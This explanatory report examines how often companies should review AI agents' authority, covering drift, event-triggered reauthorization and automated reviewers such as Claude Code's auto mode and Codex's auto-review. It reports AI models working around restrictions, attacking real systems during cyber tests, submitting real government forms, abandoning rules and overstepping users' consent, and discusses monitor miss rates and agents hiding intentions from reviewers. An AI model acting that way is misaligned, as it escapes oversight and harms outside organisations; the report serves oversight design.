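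Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence": when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Such an agent may behave well for months and then fail the first time something blocks it. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August after practice websites failed to load. Fortune confirms only that a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website. If Cross's dates are right, the same failure happened again three months later.

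More serious incidents also began with a change in the surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August.

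The error doesn't fully excuse the models. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic had already described milder forms of this behaviour when it released earlier models. It thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack.

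None of this shows how fast agents drift. Rijo points out that the October report doesn't include how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs involved misbehaviour. Without such figures for different months, nobody outside the company can tell whether the behaviour was becoming more common.

### Whether a fixed model can drift

A model's weights don't change while it works, so a company can prevent some drift in its agent by keeping the same version. If an agent that processes invoices also keeps the same instructions and tools, has no memory, and starts a new run for every invoice, it should treat a given invoice in December as it would have in January, apart from random variation. January's test results would then still be good evidence, provided that the invoices hadn't changed much.

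But a company gives authority to the whole agent, including its instructions, memory and tools, and few agents meet all those conditions. In the trading and coding experiments, the weights stayed the same throughout each run, but the text the agents had read and written changed, and so did their behaviour. Keeping the same version removes only one of the four sources of change.

An agent's behaviour can also vary randomly between runs, even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. It behaved acceptably in the other 34. At that rate, a single run would have a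 79% chance of showing nothing wrong, and a tester would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

A rare fault can look like drift even if the agent hasn't changed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 of its responses. Suppose the invoice agent did so once in 10,000 invoices. A test on 300 old invoices would have only a 3% chance of revealing the fault, but at 200 invoices a day it would occur about once every ten weeks. If the agent worked perfectly from January and then failed in March, the head of accounts might conclude that it had changed, even though it had been just as likely to fail on its first day.

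If the agent has changed, she can look for what changed and reverse it. But if it had the fault all along, returning to January's version won't help, and she has to decide whether the agent should ever have had the payment right.

### Choosing an interval without a yearly rate

A company can still estimate r, the rate in the formula for the cheapest review interval, by multiplying the number of changes a year by the share of them that make the grant unjustified. The earlier figure of 0.2 would fit a company that changes its invoice agent six times a year if one change in 30 makes the grant unjustified. With weekly changes and the same share, r would be about 1.7, and the best interval for a perfect reviewer would fall from 26 days to about nine. The share is hard to estimate, and each company would have to learn it from its own tests before and after changes.

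Drift within a run is too fast for reviews scheduled by date to catch. GPT-5 mini abandoned a rule after only nine tasks, so even a daily review could come too late. Limiting the length of a run would address this more directly. The company could start a new run for every invoice, or every 20, so that the agent would have less of its own past behaviour to copy. But the agent would also lose useful context, such as having seen the same invoice an hour before, unless it could look this up in the ledger.

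The fitness test should last as long as the runs it covers. Menon and colleagues recommend simulating long tasks before deployment, because models that do very well on single questions can still drift during a long task. If the invoice agent normally handles 200 invoices in a run, testing it on 200 separate invoices would show only how it behaves at the start of a run. The company would need to include full-length runs in the test, preferably with impatient suppliers and a few misleading emails.

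Even a large test can miss a fault present from the start. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access found three cases in roughly 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, while the British test found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43. These rates differ by a factor of about 10,000, though they cover different models, tests and kinds of misconduct, and Anthropic's first search missed at least one set of transcripts. A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to another. A thousand test runs would almost certainly reveal a fault as common as the British one, but would have only a 2% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 47,000 runs.

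When faults are that rare, a company depends on finding the first failure quickly. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. A company with one invoice agent has far less to read and could search each day's log for payments to new accounts, split invoices and forms sent to unfamiliar websites, even without knowing how fast its agent drifts. A similar daily search of Anthropic's test transcripts might have found the false tip on 19 July.

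## Review triggered by change instead of the calendar

If a vendor replaces the invoice agent's model, the agent may start entering credit notes as bills the same day, and the next scheduled review could be weeks away. A company could therefore use event-triggered review, re-justifying a grant of authority whenever something relevant changes. US government agencies have a version of this for their computer systems, and a 2026 proposal would apply it to AI agents.

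### From a three-year rule to ongoing authorization

Before a US agency puts a computer system into use, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate. The official studies the security plan and test results, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and takes responsibility for it. Agencies once had to repeat this every three years. Federal News Network's *Cyber checklist is dead, long-live the new A-130* reported that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for federal agencies, ended that requirement when it revised its Circular A-130.

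OMB's revised circular, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), requires agencies to move eligible systems to "ongoing authorization". A system is eligible once it has an initial authorization and the agency continuously monitors its security and privacy protections. The authorizing official then reconsiders the risk at agreed intervals or in response to events. If a significant change raises the risk above the agreed level, the official can order a reauthorization, which may start from scratch or cover only what the change affected.

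A new official also has to review the existing authorization and either accept the risk personally or ask for changes. A company could copy this rule for its agents. A new head of accounts, for example, should decide whether the invoice agent still needs its grants instead of inheriting her predecessor's approval.

Some checks still follow a schedule under the new system. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the main guide to the process, agencies replace the authorization's expiry date with a review frequency, according to *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide from the software company Rise8. This saves work but removes a safeguard. An authorization with an expiry date lapses if nobody renews it, while a system with only a review frequency presumably keeps running if the official misses a review. OMB also requires agencies to test their security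 and privacy practices at least once a year, though not every protection each time.

Agencies could already choose continuous checks in 2014, when NIST published a ten-page guide to help them adopt the approach. GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* reported that a number of technology and security chiefs had been slow to do so. Ongoing authorization also depends on good monitoring, which an agency may not have. An agency that struggles with scheduled reviews may also struggle to notice changes. Auditors found weak access-review procedures at the Department of Veterans Affairs, though they were not assessing ongoing authorization.

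### Deciding which changes are significant

OMB defines a significant change as one likely to affect a system's security or privacy. Almost any software update could fit that description. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* quotes a slightly narrower definition from NIST, which covers changes "likely to substantively affect" security or privacy. Under either definition, someone has to decide whether a particular change qualifies, and that person may be the one who would have to do the extra work if it does.

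Walter Houser raised this problem in a comment on a NIST draft, preserved in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009). He wrote that many agencies never classified any change as significant, largely to avoid reauthorization, and warned that others might delay useful upgrades for the same reason. This is one person's view from 2009, but the incentive is plausible. If every new model meant two weeks without automatic payments, the accounts department might keep an old model long after a better one was available.

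Until February 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, required companies to get permission before making significant changes to a service with government customers. Since then, they have been able to notify the government instead. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes the old requirement as one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services.

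The new process sorts changes by type. Under the draft in FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, a company could make "adaptive" changes, which are significant but routine, without consulting its government customers. It would have to consult them before making "transformative" changes, which alter major functions. The rules launched in June 2026 keep these categories and add others, according to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). A change that affects the service's certification class requires a new assessment. FedRAMP can also require advance approval again as part of a corrective action plan, according to its *Significant Change Notifications*.

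### Recalculating an agent's authority

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that recalculates what an agent may do whenever relevant conditions change. Shajari is an independent researcher in Canada and has applied for patents in this area. For the invoice agent, the process would work like this:

1. The company, as the agent's principal (the party it acts for), sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, such as payments of up to $5,000. None of the later steps can raise it.
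2. The software gathers evidence about the agent, such as test results, and keeps only evidence that is both valid and applicable. Valid evidence is genuine and in date. Applicable evidence comes from conditions that match the agent's present state and surroundings.
3. The remaining evidence supports claims, such as "this agent enters credit notes correctly".
4. The company's policy turns those claims into the agent's effective authority, which is what it may do now. If the claim about credit notes loses its support, for example, the agent might keep reading invoices but need approval to edit the ledger.
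5. If the effective authority has changed, its version number goes up by one. Approvals issued under the old number become void.

In short,

effective authority = F(ceiling, present state, usable evidence, supported claims, policy) ≤ ceiling

Here F stands for rules that each company has to write. The sign ≤ means that the ceiling would permit everything the effective authority permits.

Checking that evidence is applicable as well as valid fixes a weakness in simple expiry dates. Suppose the invoice agent passes a fitness test that is good for 30 days, and the vendor replaces the model on day ten. The result is still genuine and unexpired, but it describes a different agent. A server that checked only the date would keep renewing the agent's token for another 20 days.

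Evidence can also stop applying when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's main example is a trading agent that has passed its tests in calm markets. If prices become far more volatile than they were in those tests, the results no longer support letting it trade alone. It's enough to show that the evidence of the agent's safety doesn't cover the new conditions, even if nobody has shown that the agent has become unsafe. Similarly, a test on invoices in dollars is weak evidence of how the invoice agent will handle its first invoice in yen.

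### An approval that goes out of date in a queue

The version number keeps an agent from acting on an approval that has gone out of date while the action was delayed. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads the software to cut the agent's trading limit, which raises the version number to 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software refuses it because the two numbers don't match. The agent may be able to request approval again, but the order would have to pass every check under version 42.

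Shajari also cites a case similar to the invoice agent's from OWASP, a software security non-profit. A purchasing agent gets approval for a series of purchases and keeps using it after its user's spending limit falls. OWASP recommends authorising every action separately, which would also stop the trading order if the check took place just before the order went out. Checking the version number is a quick way to find out whether an earlier approval still stands.

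This method is imprecise, though, because Shajari's software keeps one version number for all of an agent's authority. If the company withdrew the invoice agent's right to email suppliers, every approved payment in the queue would need approval again. Shajari also describes an $8,000 order, within a $10,000 limit, that loses its compliance clearance while it waits. The version number stays the same because the agent's general authority hasn't changed. He proposes a second number for such cases but hasn't built it.

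Checking the version number can't undo a payment that the bank has already accepted. Even if the number is checked just before the payment is sent, the agent's authority could change in the short gap before the bank accepts it. To close that gap, the bank would have to check the version number as it accepted the payment, which an ordinary bank has no reason to do.

### Tests with a simulated broker

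Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading program, and tested it in six main scenarios. In the market test, the principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, but the policy initially allowed only $10,000.

| Event in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a permitted share order, an options trade and an unlisted product | The software allows the first and refuses the others |
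| A different model replaces the one that the evidence covers | The agent's authority shrinks |
| The market leaves the conditions covered by the evidence | The limit falls to $1,000 and the agent may only propose practice orders, until the market returns to normal |
| The same kind of change occurs under a more risk-tolerant policy | The limit is $5,000 and real trading continues |
| Someone changes the dashboard's colour theme | Nothing changes |
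| The agent uses an approval from version 1 after the number has risen to 2 | The software refuses it before it reaches the broker |

These results show that the software follows its rules, including the useful rule of ignoring irrelevant changes. But Shajari wrote the framework, the code and the tests, and acknowledges that this isn't independent validation. The tests used a simulated broker and sent the old approval straight to the final check, so they didn't reproduce the example of an order waiting in a queue.

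Shajari also fed each change directly into the software, so the tests can't show how quickly a company would notice a real market disruption or whether a detector could recognise a misbehaving agent. He didn't test a gradual increase in an agent's authority, or compare his system with simpler ones, such as short-lived permissions combined with a hand-written list of triggers. A company would need that comparison to decide whether the added complexity was worthwhile.

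In a separate speed test, recalculating an agent's authority took less than four millionths of a second. That doesn't include the time to gather the evidence, which may require running the agent on hundreds of old invoices.

### Changes that trigger nothing

Somebody has to decide in advance which changes matter. Shajari's software ignored the new colour theme because nothing in its list of dependencies connected the theme to the evidence. It would also have ignored a dangerous change if he had left that change's connection to the evidence off the list. He doesn't claim that his method makes the list complete, or that the list takes less work to maintain than an ordinary list of triggers.

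Some dangerous changes would be hard to list. In the coding experiments, agents abandoned rules after reading comments in the code, and few companies would think to record a new comment as a change to the agent. A company could treat every unlisted change as significant, but that would produce many pointless reviews.

Even a complete list is useless if nobody notices the change. If the vendor updates the model without telling anyone, the agent's version number stays the same and its old approvals remain usable. A company can reduce this risk by having its software check the model's version before every run, but it has no such check for a supplier that changes banks without notice.

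Small changes can also add up. A manager might edit the invoice agent's instructions 20 times in a year, each time too slightly to trigger a review, until they barely resemble the ones the company approved. Even a reviewer who checked every edit might never object if they compared each version only with the one before it. At a calendar review, the reviewer can compare the current instructions with those in force at the last full approval.

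For these reasons, a calendar review remains useful as a backstop, much as people with security clearances still fill in a questionnaire every five years despite automatic record checks. It can also find faults that were there from the start, which no change would reveal. But it can happen less often if triggers catch most problems, because it has to deal only with the lapses they miss. If they catch 90% of lapses, r in the formula for the best interval falls to a tenth of its former value, and the interval becomes about three times as long.

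### When changes are too frequent

An agent that changes every day could be under review every day. The earlier figures for the invoice agent's payment right give a rough idea of when this becomes too expensive. In that example, a perfect review costs $5 and one change in 30 makes the grant unjustified. Suppose the company notices nine changes in ten and reviews the grant immediately after each one it notices.

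| Changes per year | Yearly cost with calendar reviews only | Yearly cost with triggered reviews and a calendar backstop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $141 (review every 26 days) | $72 (backstop every 82 days) |
| 52 | $416 (every 9 days) | $366 (every 28 days) |
| 365 | $1,103 (every 3 days) | $1,991 (every 10 days) |

With six changes a year, triggers cut the cost by about half. With weekly changes they barely help, and with daily changes it is much cheaper to review every three days and look at several changes together. Triggered and scheduled reviews cost the same at about 77 changes a year, or at only about eight if each review costs $50 because it includes a proper test.

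A company can avoid much of this expense by sorting changes, as FedRAMP does. New supplier phone numbers, for example, may make up most of the daily changes, but they needn't trigger a review because they almost never affect whether an agent's authority to make payments is justified.

An attacker could also trigger constant reviews on purpose. Shajari describes how someone might repeatedly create evidence that seems to count against the agent, so that the software keeps cutting its authority and cancelling its pending work. A person with a grudge could send the company false complaints about the invoice agent until it stopped paying suppliers. Shajari suggests looking for a second source before acting on ambiguous evidence, and waiting before restoring authority so that it isn't repeatedly cut and restored. A confirmed security failure should still lead to an immediate response.

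### A trigger list for the invoice agent

A company could respond to a change in three ways. It could suspend a grant, so that the agent can't use it until someone has made a new decision. It could narrow the grant, for example by lowering a limit or requiring a person's approval. Or it could re-test, which means leaving the grant in place while it gathers fresh evidence of need or fitness by a fixed deadline. The list might look like this:

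| Event | Read invoices | Email suppliers | Edit the ledger | Pay up to $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token for this grant turns up elsewhere | Suspend | Suspend | Suspend | Suspend |
| The vendor replaces the model | Re-test | Narrow: staff check each email | Narrow: staff check each entry | Suspend |
| Someone edits the instructions or adds a tool | Re-test | Re-test | Re-test | Narrow: a person approves each payment |
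| The company sells a subsidiary | Narrow: remove its folder | Narrow: remove its suppliers | Narrow: remove its accounts | Narrow: remove its suppliers |
| A supplier changes its currency or invoice format | No action | No action | Re-test | Narrow: a person approves payments to that supplier |
| Staff corrections double within a week | No action | Re-test | Narrow: staff check each entry | Narrow: limit of $500 |
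| The log shows a split invoice | No action | No action | Re-test | Suspend |
| A new head of accounts takes over | Re-test | Re-test | Re-test | Re-test |

The responses are strictest for payments because payments are the hardest to reverse. Reading invoices is usually harmless, but a new tool might let the agent send them outside the company, so its permission to read them needs a re-test too. Requiring a person's approval is only a temporary measure because approvers miss so much.

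A planned model change needn't interrupt payments. The company can let the old version keep making payments while testing the new one on past invoices, then transfer the payment right if the new version passes. Shajari similarly suggests keeping a changed agent away from consequential actions until the software has worked out its new authority. Suspension would then be necessary only when the vendor changed the model without warning.

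Whenever the company suspends or narrows the payment right, it also has to deal with approved payments that haven't gone out. With a version number, they would all go back for a new decision. A small company could take them out of the queue and have the head of accounts review them by hand.

Restoring a grant should usually take longer than removing it. After a new model passes its tests, the company might set the payment limit at $500 for two weeks and raise it to $5,000 only if staff find few errors. Shajari also expects that agents may need to lose authority faster than they regain it.

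The list of triggers will be incomplete at first, and the calendar review can help find what's missing. Every quarter, someone could compare the agent's model, instructions, tools and saved notes with those at the last full approval, then check each difference against the trigger log. If a difference isn't in the log, the company either missed an event or left that kind of event off its list.

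## What pace automated reviewers could sustain

The students who reviewed permissions for Baumer and colleagues took about eight seconds on each. At that speed, the European company's 71,464 decisions would take about 164 hours. Split among 855 reviewers, that is less than 12 minutes each per quarter. A daily review would occupy about 20 people full time, and an hourly one would need about 164 people working at all times.

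Eight seconds is only long enough to read a line in a list. The $5 review in the earlier calculations would buy about five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, enough to look at the log. At that pace, reviewing every permission once would take almost 6,000 hours, so even quarterly reviews would take about 13 people working full-time. A company that wants to review its agents carefully and often will have to leave most of the work to software.

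### What a language model's review would cost

Suppose that all 71,464 permissions belong to AI agents with four permissions each, or about 17,900 agents. Suppose also that the model costs $2 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes, and takes ten seconds to write 500 tokens. These figures are only illustrative, because model prices vary widely and change often.

To check whether an agent still needs a grant, the model compares what the agent has done under the grant with what the company wants the agent to do. If the model reads 5,000 tokens, including a statement of the agent's purpose and a summary of the log, and writes a 500-token decision, the check costs 1.5 cents.

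To check fitness, the company runs the agent on 300 old invoices, and ordinary software compares the results with the correct entries. If the agent reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 for each invoice, the test costs $2.40.

| One round for all 71,464 grants | Cost | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| People, eight seconds per grant | $9,800 | 164 hours |
| People, five minutes per grant | $357,000 | 5,960 hours |
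| Model, check of need | $1,070 | 199 hours, or one hour with 200 copies working at once |
| Model, check of fitness | $43,000 | 14,900 hours, or three days with 200 copies |

Testing the agent's fitness therefore limits the pace. The company could use more copies of the model, but it would still need new test cases. An unchanged agent will mostly repeat its earlier results on the same 300 invoices, and someone may have adjusted its instructions until it passed them. If staff take two minutes to confirm the correct entry for each new invoice, 300 new cases cost $600, which is 250 times the cost of running the test.

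With the earlier figures for the payment right and a catch rate of one half, the cheapest interval would be ten days if the test reuses old cases, 53 days if it replaces a tenth of them each time, and 164 days if every case is new.

Tests of long runs cost more because the model rereads its whole context before each action. In a run of 200 invoices at 2,000 tokens each, it would read about 40 million tokens, which would cost $80 if the vendor gave no discount for repeated text. The run would also take at least 33 minutes because each step depends on the one before, so using more copies would not shorten it.

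Identical agents can share a test, though. If the 17,900 agents were in groups of 200 identical copies, the company would need only 90 of the short tests, which would cost about $215 in total.

Old invoices mainly test an agent's competence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a wider range of methods for checking whether a model behaves as its developer intends: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour. It also discusses the limits of each, such as models noticing that they are in a test. A company that wanted to check its agent's goals as well as its accuracy would need some of these slower methods too.

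### The limit set by false alarms

Automated checks that take little compute can still create a lot of work for people. If a company reviews 10,000 grants every hour and the automated reviewer wrongly flags 0.5% of the justified ones, people receive about 1,200 false alarms a day. If each grant stops being justified once every five years on average, only five or six of the 10,000 do so each day. At five minutes per alarm, the company would need 12 or 13 full-time people to find those five or six among the false alarms.

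The share of alarms that are genuine depends on the review interval. If the reviewer catches every bad grant at the first check,

share of genuine alarms = rT / (rT + f)

where r is the yearly rate at which grants go bad, T is the interval in years and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Review interval | False alarms per day | Grants going bad per day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
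| Hourly | 1,200 | 5.5 | 0.5% |
| Daily | 50 | 5.5 | 10% |
| Weekly | 7 | 5.5 | 43% |
| Monthly | 1.6 | 5.5 | 77% |

US officials who vet people with clearances face a growing number of alerts, but roughly half seem worth acting on. If agents were reviewed hourly, only one alert in 220 would be worth acting on. People would soon dismiss alerts out of habit, and the company would lose most of the benefit of finding the bad grants.

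The hourly figure may be too high, because the same model will often make the same mistake about the same evidence. A person could dismiss an alarm once, and the software could suppress it until the evidence changed. But then most hourly checks would be pointless, because they would repeat the previous answer. It would make more sense to review a grant again only when there is new evidence.

The formula for the cheapest interval can include false alarms if their expected cost becomes part of the cost of a review. For the payment right, with a catch rate of one half in every case:

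| Reviewer | Effective cost per review | Cheapest interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person (ignoring false alarms) | $5 | 15 days | $245 |
| A model, with a person spending five minutes on each alarm | $0.04 | 32 hours | $22 |
| A model that stops payments itself, losing $500 per false alarm | $2.52 | 11 days | $174 |

On these figures, hourly review isn't worthwhile even when running the model costs almost nothing. If all 10,000 grants were like the payment right, reviewing them every 32 hours would produce about 38 false alarms a day, which one person could check in just over three hours. As the last row shows, a reviewer with the power to stop payments has to be much more accurate, or review much less often, than one that asks a person first.

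### Batching, risk tiers and a second check

If the 10,000 grants belong to 50 groups of 200 identical copies, the company can review each group once, which cuts false alarms from 1,200 a day to six. If each group goes bad as often as a single grant did, genuine alarms fall in the same proportion, so still only one alarm in 220 is genuine.

Risk tiers improve that ratio. The company might review the 200 most dangerous grants hourly, another 1,000 daily and the remaining 8,800 quarterly. That would produce about 30 false alarms a day, mostly about the most dangerous grants.

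Meta uses a system of this kind for computer code. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed the same. Meta's software assesses the risk of each change and approves some without a person. It has reviewed over 535,000 changes and approved more than 331,000. The approved changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. This shows that a company can hand over many low-risk decisions without many incidents. It doesn't show that the software is the better reviewer, because much of the difference presumably comes from leaving the risky changes to people.

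A second automated check can remove most of the remaining false alarms. Claude Code's auto mode, which approves actions in the user's place, runs a quick first check that leans towards blocking, then a slower second check on whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the second check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, or by about 95%. The same reduction would cut 1,200 false alarms a day to 56, and the 30 from the tiered schedule to one or two. But the second check also let through about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first had caught.

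Reviewers get more done in the same time when software puts their queue in a useful order. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. Both the order of the queue and the agent's explanations contributed. The analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails and didn't simply accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious. A harder test would be whether access reviewers question a verdict that a grant is justified, since they already tend to keep existing grants.

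### How often automated approvers are wrong

Auto mode is one of the best-documented automated reviewers, though it checks single actions rather than standing grants of authority. It doesn't check edits inside the project folder or actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. For everything else, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, then allows or blocks the action. If it blocks the action, the agent usually tries a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode brings in the user.

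Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases of "overeager" behaviour, where an agent had gone beyond what its user would approve. The system missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An access reviewer could easily make a similar mistake, such as treating a manager's request to "please deal with the overdue invoices" as proof that the agent needed a higher payment limit.

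OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little harm. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Codex would have interrupted people 720 times without the automated reviewer.

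The OpenAI reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Its false-alarm rate in that sample was at most 0.9%, and probably lower, because some of those users will have approved requests they shouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, and that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

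The share of dangerous actions that these systems miss varies greatly between tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the highest figure, from a test on deliberately ambiguous cases.

| Test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Auto mode, 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, invented cases of overeager behaviour | 9.7% |
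| Auto mode, 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour | 17% |
| Auto mode, 128 ambiguous cases | 81% |

The software misses fewer cases when the danger is clearer. Some bad grants, such as access for an agent that the company has switched off, are as clear as a dangerous command. Others are more like the ambiguous cases. For example, the invoice agent may still make daily use of its right to open the sold subsidiary's folder. A company that applied the 11% figure to its access reviews would probably be too optimistic.

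### Language models and access decisions

Researchers have tested language models more directly on access decisions, though mostly on whether to grant access in the first place. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) collected 14,682 decisions from smartphone users about whether an app should have access to things like their location or contacts, then had language models make the same decisions. The models agreed with the majority of users in up to 86% of cases.

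Disagreement didn't always mean the model was wrong. When users saw the model's reasoning after a disagreement, they preferred its choice 49% of the time. The researchers estimate that the models decided correctly in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of task. Even at 99%, a daily review of 10,000 grants would produce about 100 wrong decisions a day.

Groschupp and colleagues also gave the models short statements of each user's preferences, which raised agreement for some users and lowered it for others. The statements could also make the decisions less safe, because people tend to allow more access than an app needs. The researchers suggest leaving uncertain decisions to the user, and measure uncertainty by the probability the model assigns to its own answer. A company could similarly send people only the grants the model is unsure about, though this wouldn't catch the model's confident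 mistakes.

Models do better when the rules are explicit. *LLMAC* (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy for a model trained on written access policies, such as a rule that only a review's creator may revise it, and only before grading. Such a model would be useful for checking whether a grant complies with policy. Deciding whether an agent still needs the grant is much harder, and written rules may not settle it.

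Microsoft already sells an agent for access reviews. It collects evidence about each permission and proposes a decision in a chat, but leaves the final decision to a person. This could improve the decisions, but reviews can still go only as fast as that person makes them. In a related trial, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, randomly gave some of 162 administrators an AI agent for managing login policies. Administrators with the agent were 48% more accurate and needed 43% less time for the same accuracy. Microsoft ran both trials on its own products. If access reviewers saved as much time, a daily review of 71,464 permissions would take about 12 full-time people instead of 20. Assistance like this makes a quarterly review easier, but a daily one would still require software to make most of the decisions.

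### Full logs, no fatigue and instant suspension

An automated reviewer can read everything an agent does. At 200 invoices a day, the invoice agent produces about 400,000 tokens of text, or 300,000 words. A person reading at normal speed would need 20 hours to read one day's log. A model could read it for 80 cents at the illustrative price. Reading the log in hourly portions would cost about the same as reading it once in the evening, as long as each check covers only new text.

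Reading logs late can be expensive. OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian state government website without permission in June 2026, and the company discovered this on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), OpenAI was by then searching 50 petabytes of records for similar cases, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. Checking each day's log as it came in might not cost less in total, but a company could learn of a problem in hours instead of months.

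OpenAI now monitors more of its agents' activity as it happens. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company monitors every evaluation, and every training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers had found gaps in an earlier version of the system. Human readers alone could not cover this much activity.

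Software also doesn't tire. In the experiment where Anthropic planted dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them, compared with 13.6% for the human testers, and its results didn't worsen as sessions went on. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment.

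An automated reviewer can also suspend access at once. After a round of human reviews, administrators still have to remove access, and nobody may be at work when an attack starts at 3 am. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens had access to Cloudflare's records for four and a half days before their main export. An hourly reviewer would have checked that connection more than 100 times in that period, with new evidence each time the attackers ran a query. If each check had even a modest chance of noticing the unfamiliar addresses, the reviewer would probably have suspended the token before the export.

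Suspension needn't be costly if people can reverse it quickly. If a false alarm cost $5 in delay and $5 to pay the person who restored the payment right, the cheapest interval for the invoice agent would be about 41 hours, compared with 11 days if each false alarm cost $500. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of instant removal by having someone on call to reverse mistaken suspensions.

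### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the human testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

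Having people recheck every command would have raised the share stopped only slightly, from 89.0% with the software alone to 89.6%, or 943 commands. If the two reviewers had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the software missed. They refused six, so the commands the software missed were probably harder for people as well.

The overlap may be larger when the reviewer is the same model as the agent. Suppose the invoice agent makes errors on 2% of invoices. If the reviewer misses one in ten of these errors, whatever their cause, 0.2% of invoices still have errors after review. But if half the errors come from a misreading the reviewer shares, such as taking a credit note for a bill, it will miss all of those and a tenth of the rest, and 1.1% of invoices will still have errors.

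A model from another vendor should share fewer of these mistakes, although different vendors train their models on much of the same text. Where possible, a check that doesn't use a language model would be safer. For instance, ordinary software can compare the ledger with each supplier's monthly statement, and an unrecorded credit would show up as a difference.

The material a reviewer reads matters as much as the model it uses. OpenAI found that a code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole project and run the code than when it read only the proposed change. More evidence seems to help when it comes from an independent source and to hurt when it includes the agent's justifications, as in Anthropic's tests of auto mode.

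Errors can also spread through old decisions. Microsoft lets its access review agent consider decisions from previous rounds. If people wrongly kept some permissions last time, a model that took their decisions as evidence might recommend keeping those permissions again. The company could hide the earlier decisions for a random sample of grants and see whether the recommendations changed.

### Reviewing the reviewer

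An automated reviewer can change in the same ways as the agents it checks. Anthropic had an outside firm, Apollo Research, attack auto mode, and used the results to improve it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A company that received this update would have a better reviewer overall, but the reviewer might now miss attacks that were especially important for that company to catch.

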